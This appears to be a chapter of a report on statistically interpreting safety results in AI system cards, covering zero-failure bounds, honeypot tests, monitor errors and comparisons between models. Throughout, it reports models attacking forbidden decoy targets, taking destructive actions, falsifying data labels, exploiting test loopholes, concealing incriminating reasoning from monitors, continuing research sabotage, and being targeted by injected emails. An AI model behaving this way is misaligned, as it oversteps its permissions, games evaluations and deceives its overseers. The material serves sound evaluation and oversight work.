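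The same change of format makes two other comparisons misleading. The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% in the harder format, so comparing their score with o3's 59% in the easier one would greatly exaggerate o3's lead. OpenAI has since moved to the harder format, in which Astra scored 55.78%. The comparable figure for o3 is 44%, although the questions also changed slightly between versions. Comparing Astra's score with the 59% in the 2025 card would instead suggest a slight decline over more than a year of development.

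### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence interval does not reflect a fault that every run shares, such as the misconfiguration behind OpenAI's HealthBench correction of September 2026. The correction raised Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, slightly, from 63.4% in the launch post to 64.7% in the corrected card. The change log does not describe the misconfiguration, so a reader cannot judge whether it could have affected other tests.

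This test's scoring is otherwise unusually easy to check. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, to offset the advantage of long answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction is 3.5 points, which lowers its score from 68.2% to 64.7%. When a developer describes its adjustments this precisely, outsiders can catch arithmetic mistakes, though not a faulty configuration.

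Cheating can cause much larger errors. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR's reviewers read the transcripts and removed successes that exploited loopholes in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. AISI also reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the score.

Flaws in the test materials are harder to foresee. In a protein-binding test, OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one of five candidates was correct, but some interim versions inferred this from a variable name in the test software. OpenAI is retiring that test. On ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI says Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may be inflated for this reason.

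The settings in a report sometimes differ from those used in the test. Epoch AI found that one hosting service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for an open model, which then performed the same at all three levels. A report on that test could have stated the wrong effort level in good faith.

Differences between published versions of a result can alert an analyst to such problems. OpenAI reported three rates at which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden decoy target during hard hacking tasks: 48.2% in the launch post, 55.4% in the card and 59.6% in the appendix. The appendix uses a slightly updated test, and the earlier two figures may be based on different definitions of an attack. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary "within a few percentage points" with the model version, scaffolding and run. These rates differ by up to 11 points, so an analyst should ask what changed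 before using any of them.

### Before comparing two figures

An analyst comparing two rates needs the settings below for both. The table shows which way each setting can change a result.

| Setting | Score for a dangerous ability | Rate of successful attacks or misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Either way | Either way |
| Higher reasoning effort | Usually up | Either way |
| Larger token budget | Up, until the model stops benefiting | Often up, with more chances to attack or to overstep |
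| Stronger scaffolding | Usually up | Up if it helps the attacker, down if it adds checks |
| More attempts, with any success counting | Up | Up |
| Consensus of several answers | Up if the model is usually right, otherwise down | Depends on the more common behaviour |
| Safeguards switched on | Down, because the model refuses more | Usually down |
| Stricter answer format or instructions | Usually down | Usually down |

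Among these settings, the number of attempts is the most important to know for any figure called a success rate, while temperature matters least for a single-attempt average on a large test. When two models appear in the same table of a card, the developer probably ran them with the same settings. If so, the comparison is fair at those settings, even if the reader doesn't know what they were. The ranking may still reverse at another token budget, as it did for the two Sol models. When models come from different cards or developers, a missing number of attempts or token budget is reason enough not to rank them.

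In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators for much the same information: the reasoning setting, tools, scaffolding and safeguards, plus the budget in tokens, attempts, time and cost. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which makes results with different numbers of attempts comparable. If each attempt costs $20 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $400 on average, which would deter few serious attackers.

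The playbook makes all this "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". In the Astra card, OpenAI says that its internal report on safeguards contains details that could help attackers, and that it withheld the names of products with unpatched vulnerabilities. Those are good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak or the code that automates it, but poor reasons to withhold the temperature, the reasoning effort or the number of attempts, since an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a tester tried 15 times. Commercial secrecy is a more plausible objection to disclosing scaffolding that took months to build.

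Developers can also have an outsider vouch for the details, as Reed and colleagues recommend. When they rated reports against STREAM, details withheld as sensitive counted as reported if a third party attested to them. OpenAI already shows some confidential material, including detailed biological attack scenarios, to trusted outsiders for feedback. To help with a comparison, the outsider would have to state publicly whether both models had the same budget, scaffolding and number of attempts, and describe any differences. The analyst could not tell from a general assurance of thorough testing whether the 8.5% and the 27.0% measure the same thing.

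## Reading a result of zero failures

Many of the most reassuring results in a system card are zeros. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around Auto-review and never attacked a decoy target during hard hacking tasks. In the table of workplace tasks, Astra's rate of destructive actions is 0.0%. A rate printed as 0.0% can still include a failure, since one failure in more than 2,000 runs rounds to 0.0%. An analyst should look for the number of failures first.

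The simple confidence interval doesn't work when the number of failures is exactly zero. The standard error of an observed rate of 0% is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the developer ran the test five times or five million times.

### The largest rate that a clean result allows

If a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

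(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were above this bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

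| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n | Failures per million uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 300 |

The formula puts the whole 5% on the upper side because a rate cannot be below zero. An ordinary two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/n. The Wilson formula gives about 3.8/n. For 100 runs with no failures, the three upper limits are 3.0%, 3.6% and 3.7%, so anyone comparing published bounds needs to know which formula the developer used.

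OpenAI's appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, reports several results of zero failures along with the number of cases tested. Dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases in which a permission explicitly changed partway through a task, which gives an upper bound of 16% on the failure rate. In a test with misleading hints, OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" across 151 tasks. The upper bound there is 2.0%, so 151 tasks are too few to justify two decimal places. Apollo Research's 20,000 control runs without a false label give a bound of 0.015%, but only for that one task.

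### How far a clean result should change a regulator's mind

The bound rules out high failure rates, but a regulator may also want to know how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur answers this by comparing two possible harm rates for the model, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. (A 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.) The chance of a clean result at the elevated rate, divided by the chance at the acceptable rate, is the *likelihood ratio*:

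Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model has the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. If Λ is 1, the odds don't change, and if it is 0.1, they fall to a tenth of their earlier value.

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a result of zero failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the elevated rate against the other rate. A regulator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the elevated one a 44% chance. The table extends the example to other rates.

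| Elevated harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts cleanly | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the elevated rate after a clean result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% |

A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so zero failures is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a 0.1% rate has about a 59% chance of producing none, so the same result is only weak evidence against rarer harms.

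Kaur's "false-certification probability" of 59.4% is the chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes the test. It is easy to misread as the chance that a model that has passed has a 0.1% harm rate. That chance also depends on how likely the rate was before the test, which is why the last column of the table requires a starting probability.

The same formulas show how many prompts a developer needs before running the test. These are Kaur's figures, all for a clean result on independent prompts:

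| Aim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a model with that rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row is for a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to meet every aim at a harm rate of 1%, only the weakest aim at 0.1%, and none at 0.01%.

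Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that a single result can shift the odds under a given testing budget. With Kaur's budget of 100,000 independent prompts and an elevated rate of one in 100,000, zero failures would reduce the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The budget is plausible, since OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work used about half as many tasks.

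Rescoring the same results cannot raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive grader can help by changing what counts as an event. If the grader also counts borderline answers, the rate being tested is higher, and a result of zero is more informative.

Kaur also compares zero failures with a single failure in 520 prompts. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, the single failure is stronger evidence. When it is 1%, zero failures is 1.4 times as strong, measured on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't mean that zero failures could cancel out a known failure. At that rate, one failure would also favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model should have failed about five times. Kaur also notes that a reproducible failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, while zero failures never shows that it can't.

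### Assumptions behind the sample sizes

The harm rates in these tables are assumed, and Kaur says that published estimates for frontier models are sparse. For the most catastrophic categories, nobody knows which column applies.

The required numbers also depend on how much safer the acceptable model is. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 4,602 prompts if the acceptable model's harm rate is half the elevated rate, but about 2,560 if it is a tenth. In both cases, the numbers grow tenfold with each column.

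All the calculations assume independent trials, so zero failures on related prompts is weaker evidence than zero failures on the same number of independent prompts. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were measurably different. Because those queries represent ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

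### What counts as one trial

Many safety tests use an attacker who learns from each attempt. Kaur counts the whole series of attempts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To get a second trial, the tester has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

In one of OpenAI's tests of dots, an automated attacker repeatedly refined a malicious email using feedback from its previous attempts. None of the 2,638 attempts, which were grouped into 100 attack chains, succeeded. Counting attempts gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate, while counting chains, as Kaur recommends, gives 3.0%. The second bound applies to a whole attack chain, which is a more serious threat than a single email.

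In another test, dots received 500 emails in each of 100 runs, including 166 attacks per run. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The bound is 0.018% per email if all the emails are independent, and 3.0% per run if only the runs are independent. The second figure is safer to quote because emails in the same run reach an agent with the same history. OpenAI gives both counts for both tests, so readers can choose the unit.

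### Positive controls

A result of zero failures means little if the test would also have missed a dangerous model. To find out, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability or tendency the test is meant to detect. They run the same procedure on it and record how often the procedure succeeds.

Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of nine. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds, a failure doesn't change the odds.

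To show that a test is informative, the tester therefore needs both a high attack success rate and the success rate against acceptable models, which Kaur considers harder to estimate. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but hardly ever report how often their tests succeed on them.

### The honeypot test in the GPT-6 Astra card

The most prominent result of zero failures in OpenAI's launch material comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. The test uses a subset of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. One of these decoys, or *honeypots*, is an internal software registry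 with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator.

With no production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a honeypot in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Sol is a positive control. Its score shows that the test can provoke an attack and that the grader can recognise one. If Astra attacked at Sol's rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in just four independent runs would be about 4%. The test therefore leaves little doubt that Astra behaves differently from Sol under these conditions.

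Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation. Reaching a honeypot takes about as much work as solving some of the easier ExploitGym problems, and Astra solves 42.4% of the full benchmark. It solved its assigned problem in only 1.3% of the honeypot cases, so in nearly all of them it failed at the permitted task and still left the honeypot alone.

### Why Sol's figure varies

OpenAI's launch post gives the same 0% for Astra but a lower rate for Sol, 48.2%. If the post and the card describe the same measure, the post's "maximum at any effort" cannot mean the highest attack rate, because Sol's rate at maximum effort was 55.4%. It could mean the best score, in which case 48.2% is Sol's lowest attack rate at any effort level, and the effort settings would explain why the two rates differ.

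The launch post may count only successful break-ins, which would explain its 7.2-point difference from the card about as well as the previous explanation. It gives the share of cases in which Sol "went beyond the authorized target", and that phrase could exclude failed attempts. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version of the test in September, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, a similar gap of 6.6 points.

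It is unclear from OpenAI's text which explanation is right. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had given yet another figure for Sol, 56%, which is not 55.4% rounded. Astra's count was zero in every version, so the discrepancy affects only how much Astra and Sol differ.

### How many runs, and how many problems

The card's description of the honeypot result doesn't include the number of runs or distinct problems. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in the same test. By the rounding method used earlier for the workplace table, a rate of 0.2% is possible only with more than 400 runs. If Astra's zero attacks come from the same runs, the upper bound on its attack rate is about 0.75%.

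However, the denominators may differ. OpenAI calculated the corresponding figure for Sol from a subsample. If it did the same for Astra, the full test was larger and the bound is lower. But if the 0.2% combines several effort levels, there were fewer runs at maximum effort and the bound is higher. With 80 runs, for example, it would be 3.7%.

The September rerun allows a rough check. Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases, succeeded in 53.0% and solved the assigned problem in 0.3%, while Astra solved it in 1.3%. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number consistent with all four percentages is 302, which gives a bound of about 1.0%. The 0.75% and 1.0% bounds both use minimum numbers of runs, so if the runs are independent, the true bound could be much lower.

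They probably aren't, because a tester who wants hundreds of runs from a small set of very hard problems has to repeat each problem. If Astra's behaviour depends mainly on the problem, the repeats add little information about problems outside the test. The table shows the upper bound for 400 clean runs divided in different ways. The middle column uses a beta-binomial model, in which each problem has its own attack rate. Kaur recommends this kind of model for related results.

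| How the 400 runs divide | Runs of a problem are unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | A problem always has the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 problems, 1 run each | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 100 problems, 4 runs each | 0.75% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 20 problems, 20 runs each | 0.75% | 4.1% | 14% |
| 5 problems, 80 runs each | 0.75% | 12% | 45% |

Readers can't tell from the zeros which column applies, because the correlation can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. Sol's attack rate on each problem would help, and OpenAI could publish it without describing the problems. The choice of decoy may matter too. OpenAI says the test has only two planted services, and no number of runs can show how Astra would treat a third kind.

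A result of zero also depends on the grader's accuracy. In a later rerun that gave Astra a simulated four-hour time budget, the grader flagged one attempt on the honeypot, but OpenAI reviewed it manually and judged it a false positive. One real attempt in 400 runs would have raised the upper bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%. If a grader catches only 80% of attacks, the bound for a clean result in 400 runs also rises, to about 0.9%. Testers should therefore check a sample of the unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones.

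### What OpenAI concludes from the zero

OpenAI cautions in the card that a zero attack rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, and that a test with two planted services in unusually hard challenges is limited evidence about other tasks. It expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the card. It also refers readers to its simulation of internal coding work, where Astra still committed some serious violations.

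In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra went out of scope in 12% of samples when the instructions did not mention internet access. The 0.75% bound from the honeypot test would be far too low as a forecast for that setting.

Repeating the test later on new problems would add more evidence than rerunning the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the October card for updated versions of Astra's two sibling models. However, its table of contents lists no honeypot test among the tests of whether models obey restrictions.

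A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would elsewhere, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Sol is a poor control for this problem because it attacked so openly. A better control would be a model that OpenAI had trained to attack only when it believed nobody was watching. If that model attacked in the honeypot test, Astra's result of zero would be considerably more reassuring.

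## Testing a claimed difference between two models

OpenAI says in its September card that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A claim like this compares two rates that both contain error, so an analyst needs an interval for the difference between them as well as for each rate.

A change between two models can be reported as a difference or a ratio. OpenAI's text gives only ratios for two tests of deception. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra, and it failed to admit that its search tool was unavailable about ten times as often. A tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.01%, and only the difference shows how many failures the new model avoids. The ratio is often more useful for tests made of deliberately hard cases, because it may carry over to ordinary use even though the rates don't.

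If two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂ over n₁ and n₂ independent runs, the standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For a ratio, the calculation uses logarithms, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. If the models failed x₁ and x₂ times, and failures are rare, then:

SE(ln ratio) ≈ √( 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ )

In this formula, the precision of a ratio between two rare rates depends on how many failures the test produced, not on the number of runs. The model with fewer failures contributes more of the error.

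### Codex: 34 flags against 73

The largest comparison in the card's alignment chapter simulates OpenAI's own work in Codex, its coding tool. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 past tasks. Software imitated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated the severity of each turn from level 0 to level 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times. It flagged neither model at level 4.

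The ratio is 34/73, or 0.466, a 53% reduction. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/34 + 1/73), or 0.208, and 1.96 times that is 0.407. Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.50. Dividing and multiplying 0.466 by that factor gives a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.70, or a reduction of about 30% to 69%. Astra had 7.2 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.9.

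OpenAI's statement that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags is therefore accurate, but the true reduction could easily be a third. The simulation's estimates are most precise for the least serious flags. The rate of flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a reduction of 30% with an interval of 28% to 32%.

All these intervals assume independent tasks, but the interval on serious flags would reach zero only if the design effect were about 3.5 or more.

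### What the paired results would add

Because both models worked on the same tasks, OpenAI could also compare them task by task. Let a be the number of tasks with a serious flag for both models. Then 73 − a tasks have a flag for Sol only, and 34 − a have one for Astra only. Tasks where the models agree say nothing about which is better, so the evidence comes from the others. The standard error becomes:

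SE(ln ratio) ≈ √( (73 + 34 − 2a) / (73 × 34) )

With no overlap, this equals the earlier result. The table shows how much the interval would narrow with more overlap.

| Tasks flagged for both models | Flagged for Sol only | Flagged for Astra only | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 30% to 69% |
| 10 | 63 | 24 | 33% to 68% |
| 20 | 53 | 14 | 36% to 66% |
| 30 | 43 | 4 | 39% to 64% |

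OpenAI's text gives the totals but not the overlap. Knowing the overlap would improve precision only modestly. The third column would be more valuable to a regulator, since it counts the tasks where the new model took a serious action and the old one behaved acceptably. Thirty-four such tasks would suggest that Astra has new weaknesses, while four would suggest that it mostly has fewer of Sol's. OpenAI does mention one change for the worse, which is that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Each model had only one try per task, so some of the disagreement between them would be due to chance.

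Anthropic used a paired comparison in its June card for Claude Mythos 5. It took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or altering a production database without permission, cut each one off just before that point, and had several models continue from there. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that the differences it describes are significant in paired t-tests. A paired t-test takes the difference between two models' scores on each item, averages those differences and divides the average by its standard error. If the scores of two equally variable models have a correlation of 0.5 across items, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of items would.

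The choice of items can still bias a paired comparison. Anthropic had found that a model is more likely to act destructively when it continues a session it began itself, so Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results. OpenAI's past tasks also came from several models. If Sol had produced a large share of them, the same effect could have made Sol look somewhat worse.

### Errors in the monitor

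The interval of 30% to 69% does not account for turns that the monitor flagged wrongly or failed to flag. OpenAI's monitor is a language model that judged each turn by reading the tested model's written reasoning. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's serious actions than of Sol's.

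If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's and 60% of Astra's, the real totals would be about 91 and 57, a reduction of 38%. For the improvement to disappear, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol. That seems unlikely, but the interval can't rule it out.

False alarms would have the opposite effect. If ten flags for each model were mistaken, the real counts would be 24 and 63, a reduction of 62%. People could check all 107 flags by hand fairly quickly. Missed cases are much harder to find, because even if the monitor missed as many serious actions as it caught, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged turns would contain only about one of them.

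The simulation may also have affected the models differently. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that awareness the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness could still contribute.

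### Apollo: 17 in 10,000 against 36 in 100

In Apollo Research's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. These rates can be compared even though Astra had 100 times as many runs. The interval for Sol's rate is 27% to 46%, far above Astra's 0.17%. Sol's rate is about 36 percentage points higher than Astra's, with an interval from 27 to 46, and nearly all of the uncertainty in that difference comes from Sol's 100 runs. Sol's rate is about 210 times Astra's, with an interval from roughly 120 to 360. Most of the uncertainty in that ratio comes from Astra, because only 17 of its 10,000 runs involved falsified labels.

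The unequal split was also sensible. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, in which case it could have concluded only that the rate was below about 3%.

Apollo nevertheless said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed that it suspected a test and because the testing period was short. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its reasoning for two of them.

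The suspicion that Apollo measured probably can't explain the whole difference between the models. If Astra falsified labels as often as Sol when it believed the task was real, and never when it suspected a test, it would have had to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down from 36% to 0.17%. Apollo found signs of suspicion in only about half of Astra's samples, even at maximum effort. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo also could not read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. At the same effort, Astra showed suspicion in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Apollo's test therefore can't show how much more suspicious Astra was than Sol.

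The ratio of 210 comes from one task, while Apollo's caution is about strategic deception and sabotage in general, which Apollo looked for in six environments in all.

### How large a comparison has to be

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test of a given size detects a difference of a given size. Power of 80% is a common target, and it means that one real difference in five goes undetected. For a comparison of two rates, the number of independent prompts each model needs is:

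n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,679 prompts per model for the one-sided test and 4,670 for the two-sided test, the same figures that Kaur reports.

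Public test suites are much smaller. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, so a developer that achieves this reduction will usually find no significant change on AdvBench. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has 18.7% power, and even the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, has only 59.3%. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power.

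When such a small test does produce a significant result, it tends to exaggerate the improvement. If the true failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, testing each model on 520 prompts should give about five failures for one and three for the other, which isn't a significant difference. Seven failures against one would be significant by a one-sided test, but would look like a reduction of 86% instead of the true 50%.

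For rare events, the formula simplifies to about 47/p prompts per model to detect a halving with the two-sided test, where p is the older model's failure rate. At that sample size, the older model's expected number of failures is about 47, however rare the failures are. Sol's 73 serious flags in the Codex simulation are well above this number. An analyst can apply the same check to any claimed improvement for which the card gives an event count.

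Kaur also warns against confusing power with the ability to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate, such as when a test finds zero failures. A test can be large enough to set that limit but too small to compare two models.

### Showing that a model is no worse

A test with low power can easily miss a deterioration. OpenAI calls Astra's decline on hateful images not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the change could include both zero and a decline large enough to matter. A small test is more likely than a large one to produce this reassuring result, which gives developers an incentive to run small tests.

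To show that a new model is not meaningfully worse than the old one, a developer first sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest deterioration it would accept. After the test, it checks whether the whole interval for the change lies on the acceptable side of that margin. The table applies a margin of 2 percentage points to an invented example in which the old model answered safely 97% of the time and the new one 96%.

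| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant decline? | Within the 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.6 to +2.6 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −2.6 to +0.6 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

With 4,000 prompts, the new model's decline is statistically significant but acceptable under the margin. With 200 or 1,000 prompts, the decline isn't significant, but the developer hasn't shown that the model is acceptable either. If OpenAI had published an interval for the hate result, readers could have applied their own margin.

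Choosing the margin is a policy decision. When 3% of answers are unsafe, a margin of two percentage points allows that share to rise to 5%, an increase of two-thirds. A margin on the ratio of the failure rates avoids this problem but requires a larger sample. To show with 80% power that an unchanged model has at most 25% more failures than its predecessor, a developer needs about 300 failures from each model, or about 10,000 prompts per model at a failure rate of 3%. The developer also has to fix the margin in advance, since anyone who has seen the result can find a margin that fits it. Kaur's reporting template similarly requires the developer to specify beforehand the smallest effect a test is meant to detect.

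### "Within error bars" in the Mythos 5.1 card

Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a "±" with many of its safety results, which makes its comparisons easier to check than OpenAI's. If two results are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

In extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14), against 54% (±14) for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls their overall performance in this area comparable. The difference is 6 points and its margin is √(14² + 14²), or about 20, so Mythos 5.1 could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better. If the "±" is a 95% margin, these figures fit a test of 50 conversations per model. A test that small can't show that the models perform about equally well, so "comparable" can only mean that the test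 found no clear difference.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor also lets small losses add up. In the June card, Mythos Preview scored 70% (±13) on the same test, and Anthropic described Mythos 5's 54% as a regression. That was candid, because the 16-point drop isn't quite statistically significant (its interval runs from 35 points worse to 3 points better). The September card uses Mythos 5 as the baseline. Mythos 5.1 scores 6 points higher than Mythos 5 but 10 points lower than Mythos Preview, though the 10-point gap isn't significant either. Anthropic sometimes changes its tests between cards, but Mythos 5 has the same score in both, which suggests that this test didn't change. A regulator can prevent losses from building up this way by asking for a comparison with one fixed older model as well as the predecessor.

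Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1's results in extended conversations on child safety are within the margin of error of recent models. Mythos 5.1 scored 84% (±6), the lowest of the five models listed, and Mythos 5 scored 89% (±5). This is a drop of 5 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The margins suggest that each model was tested on about 150 conversations, and a test of that size has about a 25% chance of detecting a true fall from 89% to 84%.

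Checking whether two error bars overlap can also mislead. If both bars extend m points either way, they stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 2m, but a difference of about 1.4m is already significant. In the June card's child safety results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% (±3) and Mythos Preview 85% (±5). The two ranges overlap between 89% and 90%, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 points, which excludes zero.

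Anthropic is more explicit about a coding test in which the answer had leaked into the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. That was more often than three earlier models, but Anthropic says the differences are not significant "due to the small sample size". In the same sentence, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did better than three other models, but doesn't say whether those differences are significant.

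### A clear decline on harmful requests

The 5.1 card also shows a decline that chance can't explain. Anthropic sent the models single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time (±0.73), compared with 97.09% (±0.20) for Mythos 5. The difference is −2.4 percentage points, with an interval from −3.2 to −1.7.

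Anthropic writes in its summary that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The rate rose from 2.9% to 5.3%, a ratio of 1.8 (interval about 1.6 to 2.1). "Somewhat" is a mild word for that increase, although Anthropic says that it graded the test strictly and that many of the responses discouraged the harmful activity while giving too much detail about it.

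With the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the same model scored 99.53% (±0.08), higher than Claude Opus 5's 98.54% (±0.14). Without the system prompt, it scored 1.7 points lower than Opus 5. On this test, the new model is therefore safer than Opus 5 for people who use it on claude.ai, but less safe for software developers who use it without that prompt.

The average over 16 areas also understates the decline in the worst area. Anthropic says that most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal substances. If each area had the same number of prompts, the gap in that area was at least 13 points, since it accounted for more than half of the 1.7-point gap in the average.

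By the simple formula, the ±0.73 for Mythos 5.1 implies about 3,600 independent responses, while the ±0.20 for Mythos 5 implies about 27,000. Anthropic may have tested the new model on fewer prompts or calculated its margin differently. The decline is too large for either to change the conclusion, but if the prompts differed, that could explain part of the decline.

### The sevenfold rise in compromised safety research

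Anthropic's June card gives the rates behind the sevenfold rise highlighted in Simula's review, in a section with findings from the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 continued to compromise the research in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The sevenfold rise is therefore relative to Mythos Preview. Relative to either Opus model, the rounded rates give a fourteenfold rise.

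Simula's summary omits the important condition that the institute had placed each model partway through a task, with a history in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research. The 14% is the share of these cases in which Mythos 5 continued the sabotage. When it started from the beginning, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. The institute calls the increase noteworthy but says it is uncertain what it implies for real use.

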